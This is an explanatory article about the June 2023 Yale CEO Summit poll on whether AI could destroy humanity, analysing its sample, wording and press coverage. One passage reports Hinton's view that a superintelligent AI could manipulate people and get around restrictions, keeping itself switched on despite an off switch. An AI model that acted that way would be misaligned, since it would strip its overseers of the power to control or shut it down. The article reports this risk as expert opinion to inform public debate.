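# The June 2023 Yale CEO Summit poll on whether AI could destroy humanity

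## The summit of June 2023 and what the CEOs were asked

In June 2023 the Chief Executive Leadership Institute (CELI) at the Yale School of Management polled chief executives during an online summit on artificial intelligence (AI). One question was whether AI could destroy humanity. Of the 119 CEOs who responded, 34% said it could do so in ten years, 8% said five years, and 58% said it could never happen and they were "not worried". CNN reported the results first, and Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* combined the five-year and ten-year groups. Much of the later coverage repeated that figure. CELI asked executives at least six other questions at the event, and they were much more optimistic about the technology in several of their answers.

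### CELI and its summits

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, who founded and runs CELI, is a professor of management practice at Yale and the management school's senior associate dean for leadership studies. He first tried out a class for chief executives in the 1980s, as a young professor at Harvard Business School. At the first gathering, according to Korn Ferry's 2011 profile of Sonnenfeld, *CEO Master Class*, one guest would not stop talking, a couple of others got up to leave, and the dean, who was hosting, told Sonnenfeld that CEOs "don't listen to each other". Sonnenfeld took the project to Emory University in Atlanta in 1989 and later to Yale, where he has taught since 1999.

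A summit today is part seminar and part talk show. Spark's *The go-to guy for CEOs* describes the 150th, held in New York in December 2024. About 200 invited guests attended, including the heads of IBM, Merck and Nordstrom, as well as federal officials, economists and journalists. Sonnenfeld led a seven-hour session in which he showed data and film clips and called on audience members by name. The discussion is off the record. Fortune's *Behind closed doors, CEOs say Trump is bad for business* (2025) reported that a later summit used Chatham House rules, which let guests repeat what they heard but not say who said it. Sonnenfeld then describes the mood and the main points to the press.

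Polls are a regular part of each summit. At the New York summit, attendees used devices at their seats to answer questions on subjects ranging from a cabinet nomination to Bitcoin, and Sonnenfeld presented the results on the business channel CNBC the next day. The polls were already making news in December 2019, when Chief Executive, a trade magazine to which Sonnenfeld has long contributed, reported a vote at the 100th summit under the headline *Poll of US Big-Company CEOs Finds Support For Removing Trump From Office*. These polls, including the one on AI, are more like a show of hands than an opinion survey with a designed sample.

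### Why the subject was AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by the following spring AI was the main topic of business news. Sonnenfeld's team counted more than 200 headlines about AI in the *Wall Street Journal* in one month. Warnings grew along with the enthusiasm. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023), a report on the poll, notes that about 1,100 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in the development of powerful systems.

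On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a shorter, starker text, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies much of modern AI. The center, a San Francisco non-profit, wanted to make it easier to voice such worries and to show how many experts shared them. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. The statement gives no date or probability, so a person could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely or a century away.

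The summit, CELI's 134th, came thirteen days later. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* placed it on a Monday, and Taylor's article of Thursday 15 June placed it in the same week, so the date was Monday 12 June 2023. Its title was "Genuine Intelligence on Artificial Intelligence", and its subtitle promised the reality behind the threats, hopes and hype. *Yale CEO Summit June 2023* (2023), a blog post by a guest of two earlier summits who followed this one without attending, listed among the participants Altman, Eric Yuan of Zoom, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods.

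According to Chief Executive, more than 250 people from business, media, government, academia and entertainment joined online. Sonnenfeld has said that 200 CEOs took part. The summit honoured the film director Steven Spielberg with CELI's Legend in Leadership Award. Spielberg told the group that he would welcome AI if it helped cure cancer, but he did not want it to intrude on writing, directing and acting.

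### The questions and the answers

Egan's article contained the humanity question and three others. Sonnenfeld released further results later that month in two commentaries for the business magazine Fortune. He wrote the first with Tian, CELI's director of research. Published on 21 June, *Speculative headlines about artificial intelligence are missing the point* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2023) described how companies at the summit were using AI. A week later, *True believers, profiteers, and curious creators* (Sonnenfeld, Romer and colleagues, 2023) sorted the wider debate into schools of thought and gave two more figures from the poll. The table combines all the published results.

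| Question, as reported | Answers | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI destroy humanity? (the humanity question) | In ten years: 34%. In five years: 8%. Never, and "not worried": 58% | Egan |
| Is the potential catastrophe of AI overstated? (the catastrophe question) | Overstated: 42%. Not overstated: 58% | Egan |
| Is the potential opportunity of AI overstated? (the opportunity question) | Overstated: 13%. Not overstated: 87% | Egan |
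| In which industry will AI have the most transformative impact? | Healthcare: 48%. Professional services and IT: 35%. Media and digital: 11% | Egan |
| Which part of my business could AI transform most? | Customer service: 31%. Staffing and workforce: 25% | Sonnenfeld and Tian |
| Is my business investing enough in AI? | Underinvesting: 71% | Sonnenfeld and colleagues |
| Will generative AI be more transformative than the internet, the car, the airplane, refrigeration and the like? | A majority said no (no percentage published) | Sonnenfeld and colleagues |

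If all 119 CEOs answered the question about AI destroying humanity, about 40 chose ten years, about ten chose five years and 69 chose never.

The executives agreed much more about the benefits of AI than about its dangers. Nearly nine in ten thought the opportunity was as large as people said, and seven in ten thought their own companies were spending too little on it. But a modest majority did not expect generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) to change the world more than earlier great inventions had. That seems at odds with the belief, held by 42%, that AI might destroy humanity within a decade. Different executives may have held the two views, because 42% and a modest majority can add up to less than 100%. Nobody outside CELI can tell how many held both without the exact percentage or the individual ballots.

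The press accounts conflict on the catastrophe question. Egan reported that 42% called the potential catastrophe overstated and 58% did not. Chief Executive reported the opposite, that 42% said yes to the idea that AI could have catastrophic implications and 58% said no. Egan's version is more likely to be correct. Yale gave CNN the results directly, and Egan reports the question in the same "overstated" form as the opportunity question, on which the two articles agree. It would be easy to misreport "yes, the catastrophe is overstated" as "yes, there could be a catastrophe".

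Egan's version has an odd implication, however. If 58% thought the catastrophe was not overstated and 58% thought AI could never destroy humanity, then at least 16% must have said both, provided the same people answered both questions. Those answers are consistent if "catastrophe" meant something short of extinction to them, such as mass unemployment or a collapse of trust in news. Chief Executive's version requires no such overlap, since the same 42% could have given the gloomy answer both times, and this is a reason not to dismiss it altogether.

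### What is known of the wording

Sonnenfeld published some of the wording of two poll questions. One was about which of several things AI had "the greatest potential to transform for my business". The other was about whether generative AI "will be more transformative than previous seminal technological advancements", followed by examples. The wording suggests that both were short questions with a fixed set of answers.

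The question about humanity is known only through press reports and a paraphrase by Sonnenfeld, and small differences in their wording affect its meaning. Egan wrote at one point that AI "has the potential to destroy humanity" five to ten years from now, and at another that it "could potentially" do so in ten years. Sonnenfeld and colleagues also used "could potentially", with "within a decade" as the time limit. Chief Executive wrote that 42% "expected it might", which is closer to a forecast. The only words these articles put in quotation marks as part of the question or its answers are "destroy humanity" and "not worried".

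The three published shares add up to exactly 100%, so few if any respondents can have chosen another answer, such as "don't know" or a date more than ten years away. CELI probably did not offer such answers, which greatly affects how the 58% can be interpreted.

CELI also wrote an executive summary of the summit, and the *Yale CEO Summit June 2023* post lists its main themes. The first was that AI was the major story of the day and that most CEOs did not think the hype was overstated. The others were the need for regulation, new tools to make the sources of information more transparent, a dispute over job losses, and the view that AI should assist human judgement rather than replace it. None of the themes listed in the post concerns the destruction of humanity, so CELI's summary apparently gave the question far less prominence than the newspapers did.

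### What the executives said aloud

Although the summits are off the record, Chief Executive and Sonnenfeld both quoted participants in this one by name. Most of the executives talked about what their companies were already doing. Doug McMillon of Walmart said that AI and better data let the company forecast demand down to the individual item and household, and that automation in its distribution centres would change the jobs there. He also advised his peers to start from the problem and not to "get enamored with any particular technology", including AI.

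James Quincey of Coca-Cola described an experiment in which the company opened its image library to the public and let people make their own Coke advertisements with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Coca-Cola then showed the best ones on billboards in Times Square and Piccadilly. Quincey said that if customers could produce very good advertising for a fraction of the usual price, the result "could be profoundly disruptive" for the marketing business.

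Steven Bandrowczak of Xerox said AI had already cut technicians' visits to customers by more than 40%. Thomas Wilson of Allstate said the insurer used it to set prices, detect fraud and value wrecked cars. Several speakers described what the systems of 2023 could not do. Peter Orszag, the incoming head of the investment bank Lazard, had tried to write an email with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but redid most of it himself. Robert Bradway of the drug company Amgen found AI useful for weeding out unpromising molecules early, but called the idea that a computer might come up with a completely new biological pathway "still fantasy".

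Most of the sharper warnings in the published accounts came from people who did not run large companies. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook who later turned against it, listed privacy, copyright and disinformation among the harms and argued that generative AI cost too much to run to be a sustainable business. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut wanted a licensing system with a commission modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, thought the fear of mass unemployment was unproven. Steve Case, the founder of AOL, worried that the big platforms would shut out start-ups once the race was over, and asked for rules to keep access open.

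No executive in these accounts explained a vote for five or ten years, or spoke about extinction at all. This is weak evidence about what they believed, because Sonnenfeld and Tian chose quotations to show how businesses used AI, and a chief executive has obvious reasons not to predict human extinction in front of 250 people. The individual votes are not public, and the technology news site Futurism noted at the time that the CEOs who shared the belief had not been named. Egan named McMillon and Quincey among the 119 respondents, and other outlets repeated their names close to the 42% figure, so readers might assume they were part of it. Both sounded optimistic at the summit, but about supply chains and advertising, and either could have given any of the three answers.

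## What the sample and the wording can support

### Fifty people at an invitation-only event

If all 119 executives answered the humanity question, 50 said AI could destroy humanity in five or ten years and 69 said "never". The 8% who chose five years were nine or ten people, and a single changed answer would have moved the published figures by almost a percentage point.

The 119 respondents were a convenience sample, a group questioned because it is easy to reach. CELI polled people who had accepted an invitation and logged on, whereas a survey of chief executives in general would draw names at random from a list and pursue the people drawn. Sonnenfeld told Egan that the respondents came from a cross-section of business, and the companies Egan listed range from retail to pharmaceuticals, but a mix of industries does not make a sample random. Executives who set aside time for a seminar on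 AI may be more excited or more nervous about the technology than their peers, and the poll offers no way to check.

Reports of opinion polls usually give a margin of error, the range around the true figure within which a random sample's result would usually fall. If 42% of a random sample of 119 CEOs gave an answer, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 119), or about 9 percentage points either way, which would suggest a true figure between 33% and 51%. That range does not apply to CELI's poll, because it accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, and CELI did not choose its respondents at random. If its guests think differently from other CEOs, polling more guests would not bring the result closer to the true figure for all CEOs.

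The poll is also an incomplete record of opinion at the summit. The attendance figures from Sonnenfeld and Tian (200 CEOs) and Chief Executive (more than 250 people) can both be right if at least 50 guests were not chief executives. But the participants quoted by Sonnenfeld and Tian include a judge who had become a partner in a law firm, a former secretary of veterans affairs, and a former head of Dunkin' Donuts who chaired another company. Neither article explains who could vote, and Gizmodo's *42% of CEOs Think AI Will Destroy Humanity* (2023) noted that it was unclear which leaders had voted.

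If 200 CEOs attended, 81 of them did not answer. Such non-response can shift a result if the people who stay silent differ from those who reply. Nothing is known about the views of the 81, but it is possible to work out limits:

- If none of them would have chosen five or ten years, the share among all 200 was 50 out of 200, or 25%.
- If all of them would have, the share was 131 out of 200, or about 66%.

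Neither extreme is likely, but if 51 of the 81 CEOs who did not answer shared the alarm, it was the majority view among those attending. If 250 people could vote, the limits on the alarmed share widen to 20% and 72%. These limits apply only to people at the summit, and the poll sets no useful limits for chief executives whom CELI did not invite.

### What "could" leaves open

A person who puts the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 1% and a person who puts it at 90% can both truthfully say that it could happen. Their answers count the same in the poll, though they would probably disagree about what governments and companies should do. Gizmodo's headline, which changed "could" to "will", fits only people near the top of that range.

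The poll therefore provides very little information about how likely the executives thought the outcome was. The 42% figure is the share who did not answer "never", not the group's average estimate of the risk. If the 69 who said "never" meant it literally, each of them put the chance at zero. The group's average would then be about 0.4% if the other 50 each put the chance at 1%, about 4% if they each put it at 10%, and about 38% if they each put it at 90%. The average could be anything from just above zero to 42%, reaching 42% only if all 50 were certain.

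"Could" may also refer to what AI will be capable of. Many people believe that nuclear weapons could destroy humanity today without expecting them to do so. Egan's phrase "has the potential to destroy humanity" can likewise mean that AI might be powerful enough to do it in ten years, whether or not it ever does. An executive who understood the question that way was predicting what AI would be able to do, and might have been quite hopeful about how people would handle it.

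Another problem is that the reported answer options combined a belief ("never") with a feeling ("not worried"), and the two do not always go together. An executive might think extinction impossible and still worry a good deal about AI, or think it possible but too remote to worry about. None of the reported options fit the view that extinction was possible but very unlikely.

The poll also apparently offered no date later than ten years and no "don't know" option. Someone who thought the danger was thirty years away would have had to choose a date they thought too early, choose a "never" they didn't believe, or skip the question, and the results don't show which of these such people did. Some of the 58% who answered "never" may have thought extinction unlikely rather than impossible, and some of the 34% who answered ten years may have chosen it because it was the latest date available. A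 "don't know" option might have drawn people from both groups, and perhaps many of them, since most executives in June 2023 had known ChatGPT for only a few months.

### Comparing the answers on catastrophe and opportunity

The catastrophe question offers a partial check on how the executives understood the humanity question. If everyone answered both questions, Egan's figures imply that at least 19 of the people who said "never" (69 + 69 − 119) also said that the catastrophe was not overstated. The table shows how the votes would have fallen with this minimum overlap.

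| | Catastrophe overstated | Catastrophe not overstated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or ten years | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Never | 50 | 19 | 69 |
| Total | 50 | 69 | 119 |

In this arrangement, as one would expect, everyone who feared for humanity also took the talk of catastrophe seriously. The 19 would rise by one for each executive who feared for humanity but called the catastrophe overstated.

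The 19 were not necessarily confused. The simplest explanation is still that they had in mind a catastrophe short of extinction. Some may have thought the warnings were justified but said "never" because they expected people to heed them. Others may have thought extinction very unlikely and chosen "never" as the nearest answer. A few may have misread the question in a quick online vote, since they had to answer "not overstated" to express concern. All of these are guesses, because CELI did not ask the executives to explain their votes.

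The puzzle disappears if Chief Executive's reversed version of the result is right, but that version would also mean that most of the executives dismissed the potential catastrophe, whereas Egan's figures show that most took it seriously. Egan's account still seems more reliable, for the reasons given earlier. The matching percentages may have caused the mistake, since both questions split 42–58 and a writer working from notes could easily have attached the 42% to the wrong side. Only CELI's own tallies could confirm which version is right.

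There is no such conflict over the opportunity question, and it supports a firmer conclusion, that most of the 50 executives who gave the alarming answer of five or ten years were not dismissing AI as hype. Only 13% of all the executives, 15 or 16 people, called AI's potential opportunity overstated. Even if all of them were among those 50, at least 34 of the 50 thought the opportunity was not overstated, again assuming that everyone answered both questions.

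The best reason to take the poll seriously despite its faults is that fifty of the executives, about two in five, chose an answer in which AI could destroy humanity within ten years. They could instead have said "never" and that they were "not worried", which would have committed them to nothing. Some of the fifty may have meant only a slight chance, or a later date.

### Surveys that ask for a probability

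A survey can avoid the ambiguity of "could" by asking people for a probability. The best-known example is a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which collected answers in October 2023, four months after the summit. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports the full results. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, offered to pay them, and did not mention risk in the invitation. Of these, 2,778 (15%) took part.

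The researchers gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each received one of three versions of the question, chosen at random.

| Version of the question | Respondents | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
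| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median is the middle answer, with about half of the researchers above it and half below. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances might cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the researchers asked about losing control gave the higher median, so wording made a difference even among specialists answering in numbers.

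A researcher who put the risk at 5%, with no time limit, would have found no suitable answer among the three in CELI's CEO poll. The executives were considering only a decade and the researchers a century or more, so the poll asked about a more imminent danger than the survey did, but it set a much lower bar for saying yes.

Large shares of people can agree that something is possible, even when they know the field. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, in which 36% of 327 language-technology researchers agreed it was "plausible" that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That is fairly close to CELI's 42%, but neither figure measures how likely the respondents thought such an outcome was.

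Who answers the question also affects the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that put a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question to the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' median. The paper lists several possible reasons, including changes to the wording, the use of bands instead of free answers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. It also notes that the audience was self-selected, as CELI's was.

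The AI Impacts survey has its own critics. Scientific American interviewed several of them for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), when the results first appeared. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction, and that some told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation. She suspected that the people who answer such emails tend to be more junior, or keen to be heard. Others were uneasy that AI Impacts had received money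 from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has campaigned on the dangers of AI.

The survey's organizers have good answers to the complaints about who took part. Grace and colleagues found that respondents' seniority made little difference to how likely they thought an extremely bad outcome was. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the survey, reports that researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. People with a special interest in the danger therefore cannot account for the result. Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to a separate question on the overall effects of advanced AI, not to the three in the table.

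The complaints about what the numbers mean are harder to answer. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully, and Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI experts are not forecasting experts. Grace also concedes that, because the question included "disempowerment", it is unclear how many researchers had literal extinction in mind. Van Erven's objection applies equally to the humanity question, which, as reported, did not explain how AI might destroy humanity or what would count as destroying it.

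The way a question is asked can also affect numerical answers. For the 2023 report *Forecasting Existential Risks*, Karger and colleagues asked a group of college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, they first gave people from the same group examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which mattered more.

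The result surprised the organizers too. In a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute that ran the study expected the effect to be weaker among experts, who had mostly formed their views in advance. Grace doubts that the effect explains the researchers' 5%. She argues that someone who meant one in a million would have entered 0% or 1%, and that researchers who have thought more about the subject give slightly higher numbers. She knows of only one study that has found such an effect.

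The AI Impacts survey contains a milder example, which involves fixed dates like CELI's. Some researchers estimated the chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by given years, while others named the years in which that chance would reach given levels. The two methods should give the same forecast, but the chance reached 50% in 34 years by the first method and in 17 by the second. CELI gave its executives two dates, five and ten years away, and they might have answered quite differently if it had asked them to name their own.

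## How the result was reported and how Sonnenfeld objected

### CNN's exclusive

CELI shared the results with CNN as an exclusive, and Egan's article was online by early Thursday, 15 June, three days after the summit. The headline began "Exclusive: 42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity", and the opening sentence described many top business leaders as "seriously worried" about an existential threat. The third paragraph quoted Sonnenfeld, who had told Egan by phone that the findings were "pretty dark and alarming". Egan first mentioned the 58% who answered "never" in the seventh paragraph.

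The article was fair overall. Egan gave the number of respondents, said the event was virtual, and wrote that the poll had found "little consensus". He split the 42% into its two parts and included more optimistic results, such as the near-agreement on AI's opportunity. He also wrote that misinformation and job losses were likely to come sooner than any doomsday. Readers who finished the article had most of what they needed to judge the figure, but it omitted the exact question and didn't warn that the guests were not a random sample.

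The poll gave less support to the top of the article. The published questions did not cover how worried the executives were, so "seriously worried" was Egan's inference. Someone who did not choose the combined answer of "never" and "not worried" might have been terrified or only slightly uneasy. The headline also referred to CEOs in general, and only the second paragraph limited the claim to those surveyed at the summit. It would have been just as accurate, though less newsworthy, to write that most CEOs at a Yale event thought AI could never destroy humanity.

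Chief Executive also published the same split as CNN in its own account of the summit, without crediting CNN. It said 42% "expected it might" happen, which overstated how certain the executives were, and other outlets overstated it even more.

### How the claim changed

Taylor's article for Fortune appeared at 6:36 a.m. New York time that Thursday. The text followed CNN's figures closely, but the headline said that almost half of CEOs "fear" AI could destroy humanity. This slightly overstated the result, because "fear" suggests that the executives thought the danger was likely enough to frighten them. A summary by CMSWire, a trade site, used the same verb.

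Gizmodo made a larger error of the same kind. It overstated the alarmed executives' certainty by writing in its headline and first sentence that they thought AI "will" end humanity, although the next paragraph went back to "could". It also understated the certainty of the other 58% by reporting that they "aren't particularly worried" without mentioning that they had answered "never".

The main error in Al-Sibai's Futurism article, *42 Percent of CEOs Think AI May Destroy Humanity This Decade*, was to describe the respondents as leaders of Fortune 500 companies, the 500 largest American companies by revenue. Sonnenfeld had told CNN only that they came from a cross-section of business. The summit's participants included the heads of the weather forecaster AccuWeather and the furniture maker Ethan Allen, both far smaller than any Fortune 500 company. The headline also changed the timeframe.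 If "this decade" means the 2020s, only the 8% who chose five years clearly fit, because ten years from June 2023 is June 2033.

Al-Sibai made a smaller mistake that helps trace how the story spread. CNN reported that 87% of the CEOs said the opportunity was not overstated, but the Futurism article referred to "the remaining 83", which is neither the right percentage nor the right number of people, about 103. Three days later, *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade* (2023), in Pakistan's The Express Tribune, repeated the mistake as "the remaining 83%", along with the Fortune 500 description and several of Al-Sibai's phrases.

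The Express Tribune then added errors of its own. Its headline turned 42% into "42 CEOs", which is about eight too few, and the line below it referred to a "vast majority" of CEOs. The first sentence said they believed that AI "will" destroy humanity, rather than that it could. Further down, the article correctly reported that 58% thought this would not happen at all, which contradicts the "vast majority".

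DailyAI's *42% of CEOs believe that AI could threaten human survival* (2023) reported the percentages correctly but misquoted people. It quoted Sonnenfeld as calling the outlook "grim and unsettling", where CNN had "dark and alarming". Sonnenfeld could have made both comments, but the article altered other people's words in the same way. It changed "preposterously ridiculous", which Taylor had quoted from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to "absurdly ridiculous", and LeCun's "off switch" to "power-off button". A person or a program had apparently paraphrased the quotations and left the quotation marks in place.

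On 16 June the Indian magazine Business Today (2023) reported that CNN had conducted the survey and that the executives believed AI could "take over" humanity. The poll was actually conducted at the Yale CEO Summit, and it asked whether AI could destroy humanity.

Tsipursky's opinion piece in the magazine Entrepreneur, *Industry's Top CEOs Say AI Has The Potential to Destroy Humanity*, places the online event in the "hallowed halls of Yale University" and calls the result a "stark warning from the titans of industry". It repeats CNN's misspellings of two executives' names, "McMillion" and "Quincy", and one of its paragraphs matches Egan's almost word for word, but it never mentions the 58% majority. It also describes the respondents as "calling for a balanced approach to AI", although no published poll question asked about that.

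Nearly all these articles, apart from Tsipursky's, gave the split between the alarmed executives and the rest somewhere in the text. The worst distortions were in the headlines and first sentences, so people who read no further got the least accurate version.

### Objections to the executives and to their fears

Gizmodo criticized the chief executives who answered the poll more than the poll itself. It argued that chief executives decide how their companies use AI, so it was odd for them to voice alarm while replacing workers with it. Its main example was IBM, whose chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had said the company would slow or pause hiring for jobs that AI could do. The affected back-office roles numbered about 26,000. Gizmodo also cited a workforce report that attributed nearly 4,000 job losses in May to AI.

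The poll's figures give some support to the charge of hypocrisy, though it is hard to prove against any individual because the votes are not public and Krishna may not have taken part. If all 119 CEOs answered the question about investment, about 84 said their companies were underinvesting in AI. That group must have included at least 15 of the 50 who thought AI could destroy humanity within ten years (50 + 84 − 119).

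Those 15 were not necessarily inconsistent. An executive may believe that the danger comes from the few laboratories building the most powerful systems, and that a retailer's forecasting software has little to do with it. An executive may also expect rivals to adopt AI anyway, so that holding back would cost the company money without making anyone safer. Gizmodo's examples concern lost jobs, and a company can eliminate jobs without adding much to the risk of extinction.

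Taylor's headline contrasted the executives' fear with the view of LeCun, a leading sceptic, that an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous". LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist and had shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He was speaking at a Meta event in Paris on Tuesday 13 June, not replying to the poll, although a reader could easily have thought he was. According to Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*, he made the remarks to the BBC.

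LeCun agreed that machines would one day outsmart people but thought this was many years away, and he trusted experts to keep AI safe. He argued that an AI system would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people could decide not to build a design if they realized it was unsafe. He compared the worry to asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. Engineers eventually made turbojets very reliable.

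The claim about timing matters to the humanity question because machines that are many years from outsmarting people are unlikely to destroy them within five or ten years. The argument about the off switch is more disputable. Egan quoted Hinton, who had told CNN in May that an AI much smarter than people would be "very good at manipulation" and at getting around restrictions. If Hinton is right, a switch won't help much once the system can persuade people to leave it on. LeCun's advice not to build unsafe systems also assumes that developers will recognize the danger in time and that no competitor will go ahead anyway.

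The political scientist Ian Bremmer mocked the respondents in a tweet that The AI Daily Brief's *42% of CEOs Think AI Could Destroy World in 5-10 Years* (2023) reprinted. He put the share of surveyed CEOs who understand AI at "58% max". The joke implies that anyone who saw a danger was ignorant, although Hinton, who helped invent the technology, was giving similar warnings. If chief executives do know little about AI, those who answered "never" deserve no more trust than those who answered "ten years".

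The satirical blog post *AI vs. CEOs on Destroying the World* (2023) came closer to the poll's real weakness. The blogger asked two chatbots how likely it was that CEOs of large corporations would destroy the world in the next five to ten years. Google's Bard answered "low, but not impossible", and the other chatbot thought it highly unlikely that they would do so intentionally. The post counted Bard's answer as a yes and reported that 50% of the AIs consulted said CEOs could destroy the world. CELI's use of "could" allowed executives with equally faint worries to be counted in the 42%.

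Serious published criticism of the poll is scarce. In the news coverage, about the closest thing to it was Gizmodo's remark that it was unclear which leaders had responded. None of these articles discussed why the reported answers had no "don't know", or why they combined "never" and "not worried" in one answer. The AI Impacts survey of researchers, by contrast, drew several named critics in Scientific American. Its organizers had published their questions and methods, so critics had something to examine, whereas CELI had released only a handful of percentages.

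### Sonnenfeld's complaint

Sonnenfeld's first article after the CNN story appeared in Fortune on 21 June and did not mention the story or the 42%. Sonnenfeld and Tian complained in general terms about a "media frenzy" over AI and criticized both "paralyzing societal alarmism" and commercial hype. They then quoted about twenty of the summit's participants, most of them on practical uses of AI. Joel Myers of AccuWeather said forecasters had lowered a model's temperature forecasts for the Northeast by hand because they knew that smoke from Canadian forest fires would cool the air. Jamie Iannone of eBay described a tool that helped sellers write their listings. Farooq Kathwari of Ethan Allen said automation let half as many employees handle about 30% more volume than 10 to 15 years earlier.

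A week later, Sonnenfeld and colleagues, including the Nobel prize-winning economist Paul Romer, complained directly. They called public discussion of AI "sensationalist" and wrote that much of the coverage of the summit had "seized upon these alarmist concerns". They argued that the executives had expressed a wide variety of nuanced views, and that the coverage had "far overshadowed" the article of 21 June, which they called a "more nuanced primer" on how companies were using AI.

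They had a point, because Taylor, Gizmodo and Tsipursky reported only one of the poll's results, the answers to the humanity question, so their readers did not learn how highly the same executives rated AI's potential. Several headlines were also wrong. But the primer came out six days after CNN's story, too late to shape most of these articles. The summit's discussions were off the record, so reporters who had not attended had little to work with besides the percentages.

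Sonnenfeld also bore much of the responsibility. CELI chose to ask whether AI could destroy humanity and gave the answers to a news organization as an exclusive. Sonnenfeld then supplied the story's most quotable words. His accusation that journalists were alarmist was odd, since he had called the findings "alarming" two weeks earlier. In his defence, he was describing the executives' answers, not necessarily agreeing with them, and Egan may have left out more reassuring remarks.

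The 28 June article repeated, without disputing it, CNN's figure that 42% of CEOs had said AI could potentially destroy humanity within a decade. It did not mention the other 58%, the number of respondents or the full wording of the question. Publishing those details would have done more to correct the coverage than criticizing it did.

Sonnenfeld and colleagues also observed that talk of an existential threat attracts attention very effectively, and cited the coverage of their own summit as an example. They suspected that some people in the industry might be using such warnings to generate investment. They gave no evidence about anyone's motives, but they were right about the attention. CELI asked at least seven questions, and newspapers as far away as Pakistan covered the summit because of one of them.

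### The five camps

Sonnenfeld had already described the AI debate to CNN as an argument among five groups "all talking past each other", and the 28 June article developed the idea. The table combines the two accounts.

| Camp | Typical view, according to Sonnenfeld | Examples in the Fortune article |
|---|---|---|
| Euphoric true believers | Technology is a force for good, and the dangers are exaggerated | LeCun; the investor Marc Andreessen |
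| Commercial profiteers | There is money to be made quickly, whether or not they understand AI | Start-ups with barely coherent products |
| Curious creators | If something can be built, build it and discuss the consequences later | Large companies developing specific uses |
| Alarmist activists | The dangers call for strong restrictions | Hinton; Roger McNamee; Sam Altman |
| Global governance advocates | Countries need shared rules, because rivals would exploit one country's restraint | Senator Richard Blumenthal; Representative Ro Khanna; the economist Lawrence Summers |

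Egan reported that "business leaders" fell into the five camps, but Sonnenfeld and colleagues used the camps to sort "A.I. expert voices", including scientists, investors and politicians. The tone also changed. Sonnenfeld told CNN that the curious creators were "naïve believers", like Robert Oppenheimer before the atomic bomb. The Fortune article kept the comparison but also praised business leaders who were using AI "enthusiastically but realistically".

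Neither account presents the camps as a poll result or gives a percentage for any of them. Al-Sibai made this unclear by writing that the CEOs Sonnenfeld had surveyed could be "broken up into five camps", which suggests the votes had produced the groups.

The 42% are not the same group as the alarmist camp. Sonnenfeld and colleagues placed McNamee in that camp, though his published complaints at the summit were not about extinction. They also wrote that the governance advocates they described found the idea of AI driving humans to extinction "absurd". Such an advocate would presumably have answered "never" to the question about humanity, and so would LeCun, even though he opposed regulation that would hold back AI research.

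## Later polls of executives, 2024 to 2026

### What CELI asked next

CELI has kept polling its guests since June 2023, but it is not known to have repeated the humanity question. It releases only some of its results, so it may have asked again, perhaps at a summit in December 2023, December 2024 or 2026, without publishing the answers. The later results reported in the press concern technology regulation, investment in AI, competition with China and, often, American politics. They do not show whether CELI's guests became more or less afraid for humanity as AI improved.

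The closest successor to the 2023 event took place on 11 June 2024, when CELI gathered 200 chief executives online to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the internet. Chief Executive's *New Polls Suggest Big-Company CEOs Rethinking Digital Regulation* gave three results:

- 85% agreed or strongly agreed that they were "in favor of stronger government regulation of social media platforms".
- 96% called Section 230 "obsolete". This part of a 1996 law shields websites from liability for what their users post.
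- 100% "of those voting" supported the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill co-sponsored by Senator Blumenthal, who had spoken at the 2023 summit.

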